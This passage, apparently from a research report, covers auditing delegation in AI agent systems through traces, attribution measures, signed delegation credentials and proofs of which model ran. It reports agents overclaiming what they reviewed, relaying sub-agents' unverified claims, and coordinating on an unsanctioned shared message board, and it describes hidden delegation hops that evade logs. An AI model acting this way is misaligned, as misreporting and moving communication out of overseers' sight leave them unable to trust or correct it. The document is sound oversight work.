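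The 80.7% and 93.8% figures are not quite comparable. Sub-agents completed many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete, and those that remained may have been the kind in which agents seldom admit a gap. Another possible explanation is that the main agent didn't know what its sub-agents had skipped, which would fit Anthropic's admission about Opus 5 relaying unverified claims. The experiment did not test either explanation.

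OverclaimBench also gives the main agent credit for everything its sub-agents read. An agent that wrote "I read all 519 files" would pass even if seven sub-agents had done the reading, so the test doesn't measure whether agents disclose delegation. Some agents disclosed it voluntarily. In one review, Fable 5 listed which parts it had read itself and which it had given to a search agent, and said it had verified that agent's major findings. The engineer could ask for a report in this form, then check it against the trace.

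### What a trace should record

A usable trace has one entry for each step. The entry for step 4 might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What it tells the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Braking chapter, job 07 | Which job the step belonged to |
| Step | 4 | Which action the entry describes |
| Parent | 2 | Which earlier step led to it |
| Caller | Sub-agent for wet-rail requirements | Who passed on the work |
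| Callee | Summarising tool, with its company and version | Who received it |
| Model | Unknown | Whether an AI model did the work, and which one |
| Authority | Engineer's permission to use the standards folder, but no city drawings | Whether anyone had allowed it |
| Outcome | Succeeded, returned 600 words | What came back |

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, June 2026) describes a format that includes most of these fields. Both authors work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for analysing logs. Their format requires the time, identifiers for the event and the delegated task, the human who authorised it, the agent, the tool and the type of action, such as reading or sharing. The parent and the outcome are optional, and there is no field for the model. This suits their purpose of finding out what data an agent touched, but an overseer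 looking for invisible delegation should make the parent compulsory and add the model.

Mishra and Sharad also specify who may fill in the fields. A program called a gateway sits between the agent and its tools. It creates the task identifier, ties it to a logged-in person and attaches it to every call the agent makes for that task. The agent can add notes, but the gateway treats them only as hints, so an agent cannot attribute its actions to another task by inventing an identifier. If a call arrives without a task, the gateway marks the task as unknown.

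Writing "unknown" is better than leaving a blank, because a blank could mean that no model was involved. Nian and colleagues show why this matters for enforcing rules. When they check a rule against a log, the result can be "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". Suppose the city prohibits sending its drawings to any outside model. If the log never records which tools contain a model, the result for those tools is "undecidable", however many other events the log includes.

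### Why each task needs its own identifier

Many logs record the user, the program, the file and the time. This may not be enough if the engineer has two jobs running at once, say the tram chapter and a report on crane brakes for a port. Both jobs use the same agent and account and consult the same standard on friction. When the city asks which documents the agent opened for the tram chapter, the engineer has to work out which logged events belong to which job.

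Mishra and Sharad prove that nobody can tell from such a log which task each event belongs to if nothing in the log depends on the task. Dividing the same events differently between two tasks would produce an identical log, because no field records the division. Six events can be divided between two tasks in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each task has at least one event.

The engineer could reject most of the 62 by looking at the file names, since an agent working on port cranes has no reason to open tram drawings. The proof matters most for events that both jobs could have produced, such as opening the friction standard or sending a passage to the summarising tool. Session numbers don't solve the problem, because a failed attempt may start a new session and a sub-agent may have its own.

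Mishra and Sharad simulated 3,000 runs of each of three types of task: reading from several tools in parallel, starting other agents, and retrying failed steps. As in many real systems, only 60–80% of events carried a tracing identifier that linked them to related events. Grouping events by that identifier recovered a median of 6% of a task's events in the parallel-reading tasks and 4% in the retry tasks. Typical tasks of these two types had broken into 35 and 55 unconnected pieces, respectively.

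In the second type, the same method recovered a median of 100%. Mishra and Sharad attribute this to their simulation, which happened to produce one connected trace for each task. The test therefore provides little evidence about how often traces break when an agent starts sub-agents, which is the case the engineer faces.

Grouping events that happened close together also had a median of 100% in all three types, but the measure doesn't penalise a method for including events from other tasks. A method that put every event of the day into one group would also score 100%.

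The gateway design scored 100% on the events that passed through it, but this was almost guaranteed because the identifiers it attached were also the correct answers in the test. Only about 80% of tool calls in the simulation went through the gateway. The results are good evidence that grouping by existing trace identifiers can fail badly, but they don't show how well a gateway would work in a real company.

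Keeping a trace seems to add little overhead. In a trial with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes to each entry and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls, although Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead at a larger scale. With the identifiers, investigators needed an estimated 1 to 3 query operations to answer typical questions about a task, compared with 5 to 14 without them.

Nian and colleagues also tested their own, more demanding tool, which checks each call against a set of rules before allowing it, then signs the record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model takes about 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The tool recorded who made each call, but only part of the chain of delegates above the caller. Delay is therefore a weak reason not to record calls, but linking them remains difficult.

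### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a log preserves the chain from whatever carried out each action back to the person who started the task. In the engineer's run, the chain for step 6 has five members: the outside model, the tool, the sub-agent, the main agent and the engineer. A chain can be recovered from the log only as far as the first gap, so one missing link cuts off everything above it.

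attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions

attribution chain depth = total members recovered / all relevant actions

Suppose all seven steps are relevant and the log contains an entry for each. In one version of the log, the sub-agent's session doesn't identify the agent that started it. In another, the session does identify that agent, but the tool's entry doesn't identify its caller. The table shows the number of members in each chain.

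| Step | Full chain | Recovered without the link from sub-agent to main agent | Recovered without the link from tool to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Main agent opens the notes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Main agent starts the sub-agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Sub-agent opens standards | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4. Sub-agent calls the tool | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5. Tool forwards the text | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Outside model writes the summary | 5 | 3 | 2 |
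| 7. Main agent reports | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **21** | **13** | **15** |

With every link in place, completeness is 7/7 (100%) and depth is 21/7 = 3. Without the link between the sub-agent and the main agent, only steps 1, 2 and 7 have full chains, so completeness drops to 3/7 (43%) and depth to 13/7 (about 1.9). Losing the link between the tool and the sub-agent lowers them less, to 5/7 (71%) and about 2.1. A firm that can repair only one link should choose the one nearer the top of the chain, because more steps depend on it.

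Depth means little unless it is compared with the chain's full depth, because an agent that did everything itself would have a depth of 2 with nothing missing. Completeness counts every action equally, so a log could score 95% and still be missing the one step that sent confidential drawings to another company.

Both measures can also give false reassurance when delegation is invisible. Suppose the tool's company shares no records, so steps 5 and 6 are missing from the log. An auditor who counts only the five logged steps finds a full chain for each and reports 100% completeness. The correct figure is still 5/7, because the definition covers every relevant action, logged or not.

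The firm can avoid this mistake by calculating the scores on a rehearsal, running the agent on a harmless document with a summarising tool and model that the firm controls, so that it knows every step that should appear. Nian and colleagues don't recommend a minimum score, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

### Comparing the final message with the trace

Once the firm has joined the sessions, it can apply OverclaimBench's check to the braking chapter. The firm lists every standard the agent cited or claimed to have reviewed, then looks for a step in which the main agent or a sub-agent opened that standard. If the agent claimed in its message to have reviewed 40 standards and the trace has steps opening only 26, the engineer can read the other 14 herself or correct the claim.

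The programs that OverclaimBench tested store sub-agents' activity in different ways. The researchers had to add the sub-agents' sessions to the main record before they could count anything. A firm that looks only at the main agent's session might wrongly conclude that most of the standards had gone unopened.

Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so the trace should record which passages the agent saw as well as which files it opened. Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. A trace can therefore establish with some confidence that an agent could not have found a problem, but not that it noticed what mattered or understood what it read.

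The engineer also keeps these records on her own computer and could edit them before handing them over. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, the system lets people add entries but not change them. The third links each entry to the one before it with a short code calculated from that earlier entry, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the log.

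Someone who controls the whole log could still change it and then rebuild all the links. The engineer could rule this out by sending the firm the latest code at the end of each day. Signing the log just before delivery would be too late, because a signature protects only against later changes. If the software never recorded a step, none of these measures would add it to the log.

### Models hidden inside tools

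A gateway on the engineer's computer records that the sub-agent called a summarising tool and got a result, but not what happened inside the tool. The name "summarise" suggests that a language model is involved, but tools that search documents or check compliance may also use one without their names suggesting it.

Restricting network access exposes some of these models. OverclaimBench ran each agent in a closed environment that could reach only an approved list of internet addresses. The firm could do the same and log any blocked connections. If a tool that supposedly runs on the engineer's computer stops working, it probably relied on an outside service, though not necessarily an AI model.

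This test misses two cases. A tool may contain a small model that runs on the engineer's own computer and needs no connection. Or the tool may run on its company's servers, as in the example, so the forwarding in step 5 happens there. The engineer's computer then connects only to that company, which the firm has approved. Only the company can disclose which model it uses, and the model it names may not be the one that answers. The city could require the engineer to use only tools whose suppliers disclose their models.

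### Records that different companies hold

Even if the tool's company and the model's company both keep good logs, each probably gives the same request its own number. The request might be step 4 in the engineer's log and have numbers she couldn't interpret in the other two. If every party passed the task identifier along with the request, investigators could match the three logs later. Existing tracing standards can carry such an identifier, but Mishra and Sharad point out that carrying it does not settle who may create one, how it links to a logged-in person, or whether two companies mean the same thing by an action such as "share".

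Companies also have good reasons not to hand over whole logs, which may contain other clients' data. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of how several parties can reach a joint finding when each has only part of the trace and none may see all of it. For now, the firm could give the tool's company the time and number of one request and ask only which model handled it.

Text also loses any record of which agent wrote it when someone copies it out of the agent's program, as the engineer does when she pastes the draft into her word processor. Nian and colleagues describe a method that gives each agent's writing its own watermark, so an auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each passage.

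In tests with groups of four to six agents, this method assigned 82–87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that stripped out all agent identifiers, its success rate was only 22–24%, although other methods reached at most about 4%. Like any watermark, it would need the cooperation of the company behind the hidden model in step 6, and a company willing to cooperate could simply name the model.

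### Channels that nobody records

A trace covers only the routes that someone thought to record. It would miss the engineer photographing a page of her notes and asking a chatbot on her phone. Agents can also exchange information without calling each other, such as by leaving notes in a shared folder. A trace built from parents and children has no natural place for a message between two agents when neither started the other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated OpenAI agents for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and found that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

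Mishra and Sharad suggest looking for activity that ought to be in the trace but isn't. The firm would list the tools the job should need and check the trace for any that were never called. If the braking chapter quotes a friction value from a standard that no agent opened, the value came from outside the trace. The engineer may have known it or looked it up in a printed copy, so the firm should ask her for the source before drawing any conclusion. This check works only if the firm knows what to expect. It would not reveal a second chatbot that only reworded passages the agent had already drafted.

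## Signed credentials that record who delegated to whom

An entry in the engineer's trace can name the permission her agent used, but the city cannot tell from the entry whether anyone gave that permission. A delegation credential carries the signature of whoever gave the permission, so the city can check for itself.

A digital signature is a code that a signer calculates from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if the message has changed or someone used a different secret key.

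### A credential for the braking chapter

Suppose the city keeps its brake test results on a document server, and the engineer's account lets her read and edit them. She could give her agent the password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, because the server cannot distinguish the agent from the engineer. It recommends a token that names both the delegating user and the agent.

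Her credential needs five fields: the issuer who grants the authority, the holder who receives it, the permitted actions, an expiry time, and the number of further hops (transfers of authority) allowed. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) advise limiting which files and tools an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce "read this folder" but not "help with the braking chapter". A language model can turn a plain request into such rules, but the paper recommends that the user review them.

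The agent then passes part of its authority to a sub-agent, which passes part of that to a summarising tool:

| Field | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Engineer | Main agent | Sub-agent |
| Holder | Main agent | Sub-agent | Summarising tool |
| Permitted actions | Read and comment on all brake tests | Read the wet-rail tests | Read test 12 |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 15:00 | 14:10 |
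| Further hops allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each hop may narrow the authority but not widen it:

new actions ⊆ previous actions

new expiry ≤ previous expiry

new number of further hops ≤ previous number − 1

At 14:05 the tool asks the server for test 12 and presents all three credentials. The server makes six checks:

1. Every signature is valid, and the engineer herself may still read the file.
2. The holder of each credential is the issuer of the next.
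3. No credential breaks the three rules above.
4. No credential has expired, and no issuer has withdrawn one.
5. The last credential covers this request.
6. The tool has signed the request with its own secret key, so a thief who copied the credentials could not use them.

If the sub-agent had granted the tool access to the whole folder, the sub-agent's signature would still be valid, but the third check would fail. The same check would reject a fourth credential issued by the tool, because the tool has no hops left. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a web login standard, requires checking the whole chain and preventing permissions from widening along it, but makes a limit on the chain's length optional.

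### Ways to enforce the limits

One approach builds the narrowing into the credential. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting macaroons, a design from 2014 in which any holder can add a restriction but nobody can remove one. The server starts with a secret code *s₀*, and each restriction changes it:

s₁ = H(s₀, first restriction)

s₂ = H(s₁, second restriction)

H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who holds *s₂* can add a third restriction but can't work back to *s₁* to drop the second. The server, which knows *s₀*, repeats the calculation to check the result. Delegates therefore can't widen their permissions, and they don't need to contact the server at every hop. But a basic macaroon doesn't identify who added each restriction, so the city would also need signatures to learn who delegated to whom.

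Another approach requires a central server to approve every delegation. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), a draft standard, proposes that this server issue each new credential only if its permissions are narrower than those of the previous one. Credentials would last at most an hour, and withdrawing the first would cancel all the others. However, nobody could delegate while the server was down.

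Sweeney's draft also addresses a flaw in OAuth, the standard that lets you grant an app access to your calendar. OAuth's rules for exchanging tokens let a dishonest go-between combine the user's credential from one job with the agent's credential from another, and so get a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened. Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for each hop that names both credentials, both agents and the permitted actions.

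Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep permissions in a live database and check it at every request. An agent gets access to a file only if it is working in the right project and a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may open that file. They prove that their rules never grant an agent access without such a person at the start of the chain.

Signed delegations can also carry conditions, such as reading a mailbox only from inside the company's network. The system checks the condition at each request, so access ends when the condition is no longer met. Other delegations may require approval from several people, and the city could require this for its engineering drawings. A depth limit of zero forbids further delegation, and a limit of one allows it once.

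Ibrahim and Li measured the delay on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even with almost 800,000 recorded relationships. The mean check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because some checks were much slower than the median. Recording a new delegation took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds. These delays are small, but the timings don't isolate the delay added by a depth limit. The design also assumes one trusted centre that every agent can reach, and the companies in the tram chain share no such centre.

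### What the main proposals bind together

South and colleagues build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. A service can therefore check the person, the agent and the permission together.

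Verifiable credentials rely less on a central login company. An issuer signs a claim about a holder, who keeps it in a digital wallet and shows it to anyone who needs to check it. The holder often has a decentralised identifier, a name tied to a public key that the holder controls. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) prefer these identifiers to email addresses because people can copy and retire agents in moments, across platforms that share no registrar. They would tie the identifier to the agent's model, its past behaviour and a responsible human. But anyone can create a valid identifier at almost no cost, so the city would still need someone it trusts to vouch for the agent behind the identifier.

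"Know your agent" services provide that kind of vouching. They assess an agent before others deal with it, adapting the checks banks make on new customers. *AI Identity* points out two weaknesses: the same agent can behave differently when given new instructions, and an assessment of one agent places no limits on the next agent it delegates to.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, treats an agent as a running program that needs its own identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent one identifier and short-lived credentials, and keeping the credentials out of the language model's reach so that nobody can trick the model into revealing them. The document acknowledges that a tool may itself be another AI agent but leaves communication inside and between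 tools out of scope, so it doesn't cover the summarising tool's call to an outside model.

### Which standards are in use

The table gives the latest status found for each approach, with a date where it may since have changed.

| Approach | What it ties together | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | A user and the app or agent acting for them | In wide use for one hop |
| Three-token design of South and colleagues | User, agent and signed permission | Research proposal |
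| SPIFFE, an identity system for programs | A running program and a short-lived key | In production use |
| Verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers | Claims about a holder and the holder's key | Published standards, with early products for agents |
| "Know your agent" | An agent and a vendor's assessment | On sale, in incompatible formats |
| IETF framework for agents | An agent, its key and the user it acts for | Working group draft |
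| IETF identity chaining | A user's identity across organisations | Approved and awaiting publication in August 2026 |
| Delegation chain for OAuth | Every hop in a chain | Individual draft, due to expire on 8 December 2026 |
| Work by NIST, the US standards institute | No credential format yet | Concept paper, as of April 2026 |

The IETF's working group on program identity has adopted the framework by Kasselman and colleagues and renamed it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, already adapts the framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer.

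Identity chaining is further along. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to exchange a token from one organisation for access at another while preserving the user's identity. According to the IETF's notes on the draft, it has many implementations, including one in the login software Keycloak. Sweeney says, however, that the method doesn't limit what each hop may do. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed record of every hop that would also prevent permissions from widening along the chain, but no working group has adopted the draft.

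The three-hop example therefore works only if every company agrees on a format. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain, and no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If the sub-agent has permission to "read" a file, one company's server might treat "summarise" as a kind of reading, and another might not. No standard ensures that the companies' logs of the same delegation match. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully see which of their agents communicate with each other.

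Many organisations can't yet record even the first delegation in a chain. In the same survey, 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If three agents use one key, the key doesn't identify which of them opened a file.

### Liability firebreaks

A depth limit stops a delegation chain but doesn't settle who is liable if something goes wrong before the end. Under Tomašev and colleagues' liability firebreak, the agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or ask the human for fresh authority.

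An AI agent has no legal standing and can't pay damages, so the first choice means the company or person operating it accepts liability. In the tram example, the company that sells the agent offers only its standard terms. Unless those terms make the company liable for the summarising tool, the agent has to stop before calling it. The engineer could then refuse, or sign a new credential that names the tool's company and the files it may receive.

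An existing extension to OpenID Connect lets the agent ask for her approval through a login provider, which sends the request to her phone. But if the agent asked about each of her 40 standards separately, she would soon approve requests without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this "alarm fatigue" and want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as sending an external email. A single request covering all 40 standards, one named tool and one afternoon would be easier to judge.

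They also suggest signed spending limits, which cap how much an agent can lose on a purchase. These limits suit purchases better than engineering, since a €50 limit on the tool's fees would not cap the cost of a wrong safety margin.

The first choice has an advantage when the city can't see the delegation. If the operator accepts liability for everything downstream, the city can claim for a loss caused by a model it never knew about. The second choice protects the city only if the agent stops and asks before passing the work on.

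### Hops without a credential

In the tram example, the summarising tool reads test 12 with valid authority, then sends the text to a model run by another company. That model needs no credential because it never makes a request that the city's server could refuse. The limit "Further hops allowed: 0" prevented the tool from passing on its right to open the file, but not from sharing the file's contents.

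The server sees the same three credentials whether the tool writes the summary itself or forwards the text. In terms of probability,

P(valid chain | hidden hop) = P(valid chain | no hidden hop)

so a valid chain gives the city no reason to change its estimate of how likely a hidden hop is. It shows that the engineer, the main agent and the sub-agent authorised the disclosed hops. A longer chain with stronger signatures would have the same limitation.

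A hidden hop can also come before the first credential. If the engineer logs in and lets a browser agent operate the page, the server can identify only her account, not the agent. The server also can't verify that a credential belongs to only one running agent. *AI Identity* describes how an operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent under the same identity. Requiring a signature on every request doesn't prevent this if the operator gives each copy the secret key.

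### Refusing access without a credential

The usual reply is that services can turn away anyone who has no credential. This works when a delegate needs the principal's system to do the job. A hidden agent can't change the city's register of drawings, pay an invoice or start a brake test if the system requires a credential for each action and no authorised party will act on the agent's behalf. Sweeney's design makes it harder to lend out access, because the central server uses the password itself and gives the agent only the result.

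The agent can still copy the result. If it contains the brake tests, the agent can give them to any model. Refusing access therefore lets the city control who can act on its systems, but gives it little control over who does the thinking. It would not have stopped the ICML reviewers who gave papers to a language model, since they already had the papers. Nor would it stop crowd workers from pasting a complaint into a chatbot, or an engineer from using a model that runs on her laptop.

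For confidential drawings, the city could go further and let people view them only on computers it controls, with other connections blocked. This would stop direct copying to an outside model, although an engineer could still photograph the screen. The expense would be hard to justify for a list of published standards.

Strict refusal can also make delegation harder to see. *AI Identity* argues that employees whose agents lack approved credentials keep using those agents through channels that nobody logs. Refusal is hardest on people without an IT department, such as the freelance engineer, who may be just as trustworthy as a large firm with managed credentials. The city could reduce this problem by issuing her a credential, and by requiring one only for confidential files and for actions that change its records.

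### Privacy costs

A system that records every delegation also records how people work. With OpenID Connect, services generally depend on a central provider to issue and check tokens, and the provider's logs could show when the engineer's agent was active and which services it used. Changing the agent's key for every session, as Sweeney recommends, would make the agent harder to track but would not hide the engineer, whose identifier stays in each credential.

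With verifiable credentials, the engineer's agent could show that it may read brake tests without disclosing her other permissions. A zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could even confirm that the agent holds a valid credential without showing the credential. But there would still be a record that someone asked for proof, and when. *AI Identity* warns that these records could be combined to map the behaviour of all of an organisation's agents. An auditor needs to connect the records to reconstruct a job, but privacy requires keeping them apart, and *AI Identity* found no framework that allows such audits while protecting privacy.

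The consulting firm may not want to show the city the full chain, because the city could then identify the firm's suppliers and hire them directly next time. The firm could instead send the signed report that Tomašev and colleagues propose and leave out the suppliers' names, but then the city again wouldn't know who did the work. The contract could require the names and permissions at each hop, and let the firm withhold the detailed timings unless a dispute arises.

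## Proving which model ran or that a person was present

In the tram example, the summarising tool needed a credential to open test 12, but the outside model that received the text needed none. The city would know more if that model's company could prove which model wrote the summary, or if the engineer could prove that she set the safety margin herself. Schemes exist for both kinds of proof, but each proves less than a buyer might assume.

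### How a processor attests to a model

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the software it runs. It is designed to keep even the machine's owner from seeing or changing what happens inside. Recent versions cover graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, as well as the central processor.

Cai and colleagues describe how a company could serve a model this way. For the city's complaint-sorting service, the steps would be:

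1. **Publish the expected value.** The company publishes the source code of its serving program, along with a measurement, which is a short code calculated from the software. Changing any part of the software changes the measurement.
2. **Measure the software.** When the machine starts, the central processor measures the core of the operating system and its start-up files. One of those files is a program that checks everything on the disk, so the measurement indirectly covers the serving program too.
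3. **Check the model.** The serving program calculates a similar code, called a hash, from the model's weights and compares it with the hash on record for that model's name.
4. **Create a key.** The serving program generates a secret key that stays inside the TEE, and a matching public key.
5. **Sign a report.** The processor signs a report that ties the public key to the measurement, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The GPU supplies its own report.
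6. **Compare.** The city checks the signatures, compares the measurement with the published value, and sends its complaints over a connection that only the program inside the TEE can read.

The key prevents the company from showing the city a genuine report from one machine while answering the city's requests on another.

If the model is open-weight, anyone can calculate the hash of the official file, so the city can confirm the exact version. With a closed model, the city can confirm only that the same name always goes with the same hash. It would notice if the developer quietly switched models, which it couldn't reliably detect from the replies alone. But it would have to trust the developer about what the file contains.

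### What attestation costs

Cai and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one H100 GPU with and without a TEE. The TEE reduced throughput more with one request at a time than with 64, but the delay before the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) also measured H100s and found that the throughput loss shrank as the machine handled more requests and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 in paired runs that differed only in the protection.

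| Source | Setting | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100, one request at a time | 15% |
| Cai and colleagues | One H100, 64 requests at once | 3% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100s | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% |
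| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | 3% |

Most of the slowdown on unpatched software comes from sending each GPU instruction separately through an encrypted channel. Sending many instructions as one package nearly removes it. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but their method is sound and their low figures agree with the others. A provider can therefore no longer claim that attestation is too slow, although it might reasonably say that configuring it takes skilled staff.

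### What the customer still has to trust

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed that the security held. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because every report depends on the manufacturer's certified key. The customer also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a trend towards TEEs that run with very little overhead but give up resistance to physical attacks. NVIDIA's document on the H100 puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

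That exclusion matters more here than in most uses of a TEE because a customer who suspects model substitution fears the provider, which may have the machine in its own building, whereas a hospital renting a cloud server mainly fears other people's software. The city could ask for the model to run in a large cloud company's data centre, so that a dishonest provider would need the cloud company's help to tamper with the chips.

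An attested program can also pass work to an unattested model. If the published program forwards difficult complaints to another company, its measurement still matches, because forwarding is part of the program. Someone has to check the source code for outgoing connections. Even that may not be enough with an agent, because the attested model might write a request for a summary and software outside the TEE might then send the request to any model.

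A TEE also doesn't catch software faults, because it would correctly attest to a faulty program. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one such fault, a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely words.

Few customers can ask for such a report today. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs outlined a system that gives a server the keys to encrypted data only if the server's measurement matches. Anthropic presents it mainly as a way to protect users' data and its own model weights. noze writes that logs are still what companies can show an auditor from production systems, and that Amazon's Bedrock service does not log model requests by default.

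### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Inference is the process of running a model to get a reply, and the provider proves the equation

reply = F(weights, prompt, seed)

where F is an exact description of the model's arithmetic and the seed fixes its random choices. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. For each reply it then computes a proof, which the customer can check against the commitment without having the weights.

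Until recently this was hopelessly slow for large models. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an earlier estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days with a system called zkLLM. Several faster systems appeared in 2026:

- **DeepProve**, by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proves every generated token, but the researchers tested it on GPT-2 and Gemma 3, which are small or old models.
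- **FlashProve**, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced in November, works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.
- **Sable**, by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, works on models of about 30 billion parameters.

The table takes FlashProve's figures from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

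| System | Speed | Time to check a proof | Size of a proof | Time to prove, compared with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 86–174 tokens a minute | 1–3.7 s | – | – |
| FlashProve | 110 tokens a second | 17 s | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 72–94 times |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 44 tokens a second | 19 s | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 times |

The last column makes Sable look slightly better than it should because Solberg compared the proof with Sable's own serving software, which takes about 2.7 times as long as a standard system to read a long prompt.

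The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely next token after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof treats it as a shorter reply. A Sable proof covers every token, the random sampling and the point where the reply stops. But unlike FlashProve, which hides the model's weights, Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

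Exact arithmetic also makes F a slightly different model from the original. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding depends on the machine, so F has to use whole numbers instead. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. The provider has to serve this version to customers, and the city should test it on its own complaints before accepting it.

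A cryptographic proof also depends on a correct checking program. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's team wrote a machine-checked proof that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the program people run all match. The commitment also does not prove the model's name. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the official file if the weights are open, but if they are closed, the customer must again rely on the developer.

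The city could save all the replies, pick 30 at random each month and demand proofs of only those. If the company had used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, the chance of the sample including at least one substituted reply would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 30 proofs of that size would cost less than $2. The company must not know in advance which replies the city will pick, and a missing proof has to count as a failure.

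This works only if the substitute's replies differ from the real model's. The equation shows that the committed model gives this reply to this prompt, not that the company ran it when the complaint came in. If the reply is the single word "safety", a cheap model will often give the same answer, and the company can run the real model later to produce a valid proof. The city would have overpaid but still received the right label. With a reply of several sentences, such a match is very unlikely.

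*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation and checks only part of the run. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the model. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full zkLLM proof. This gives the customer weaker evidence, because a single check could miss cheating elsewhere in the model.

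### Recomputing a sample of replies

An auditor with a copy of the model can also rerun it and compare the replies, but these can differ even when the same model produced both. Rounding depends on the GPU and on how many requests it handles at once, and a tiny difference can change a word and then everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one Qwen model, with no random sampling, gave 80 different replies.

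Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this by checking one token at a time. The provider and the auditor agree on a seed, which determines a random number *g* for every possible next token. The model adds these numbers to its raw scores ℓ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

z(token) = ℓ(token) + T × g(token)

The auditor feeds the finished reply into the trusted copy and calculates, for each position,

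difference = highest z − z(token in the reply)

Suppose the three leading candidate tokens have totals of 8.31, 8.29 and 6.10. If the service returned the first, the difference is 0. If it returned the second, the difference is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned the third, the difference is 2.21, which is suspicious. The auditor caps extreme values, averages over hundreds of tokens, and compares the result with results from machines known to run the claimed model.

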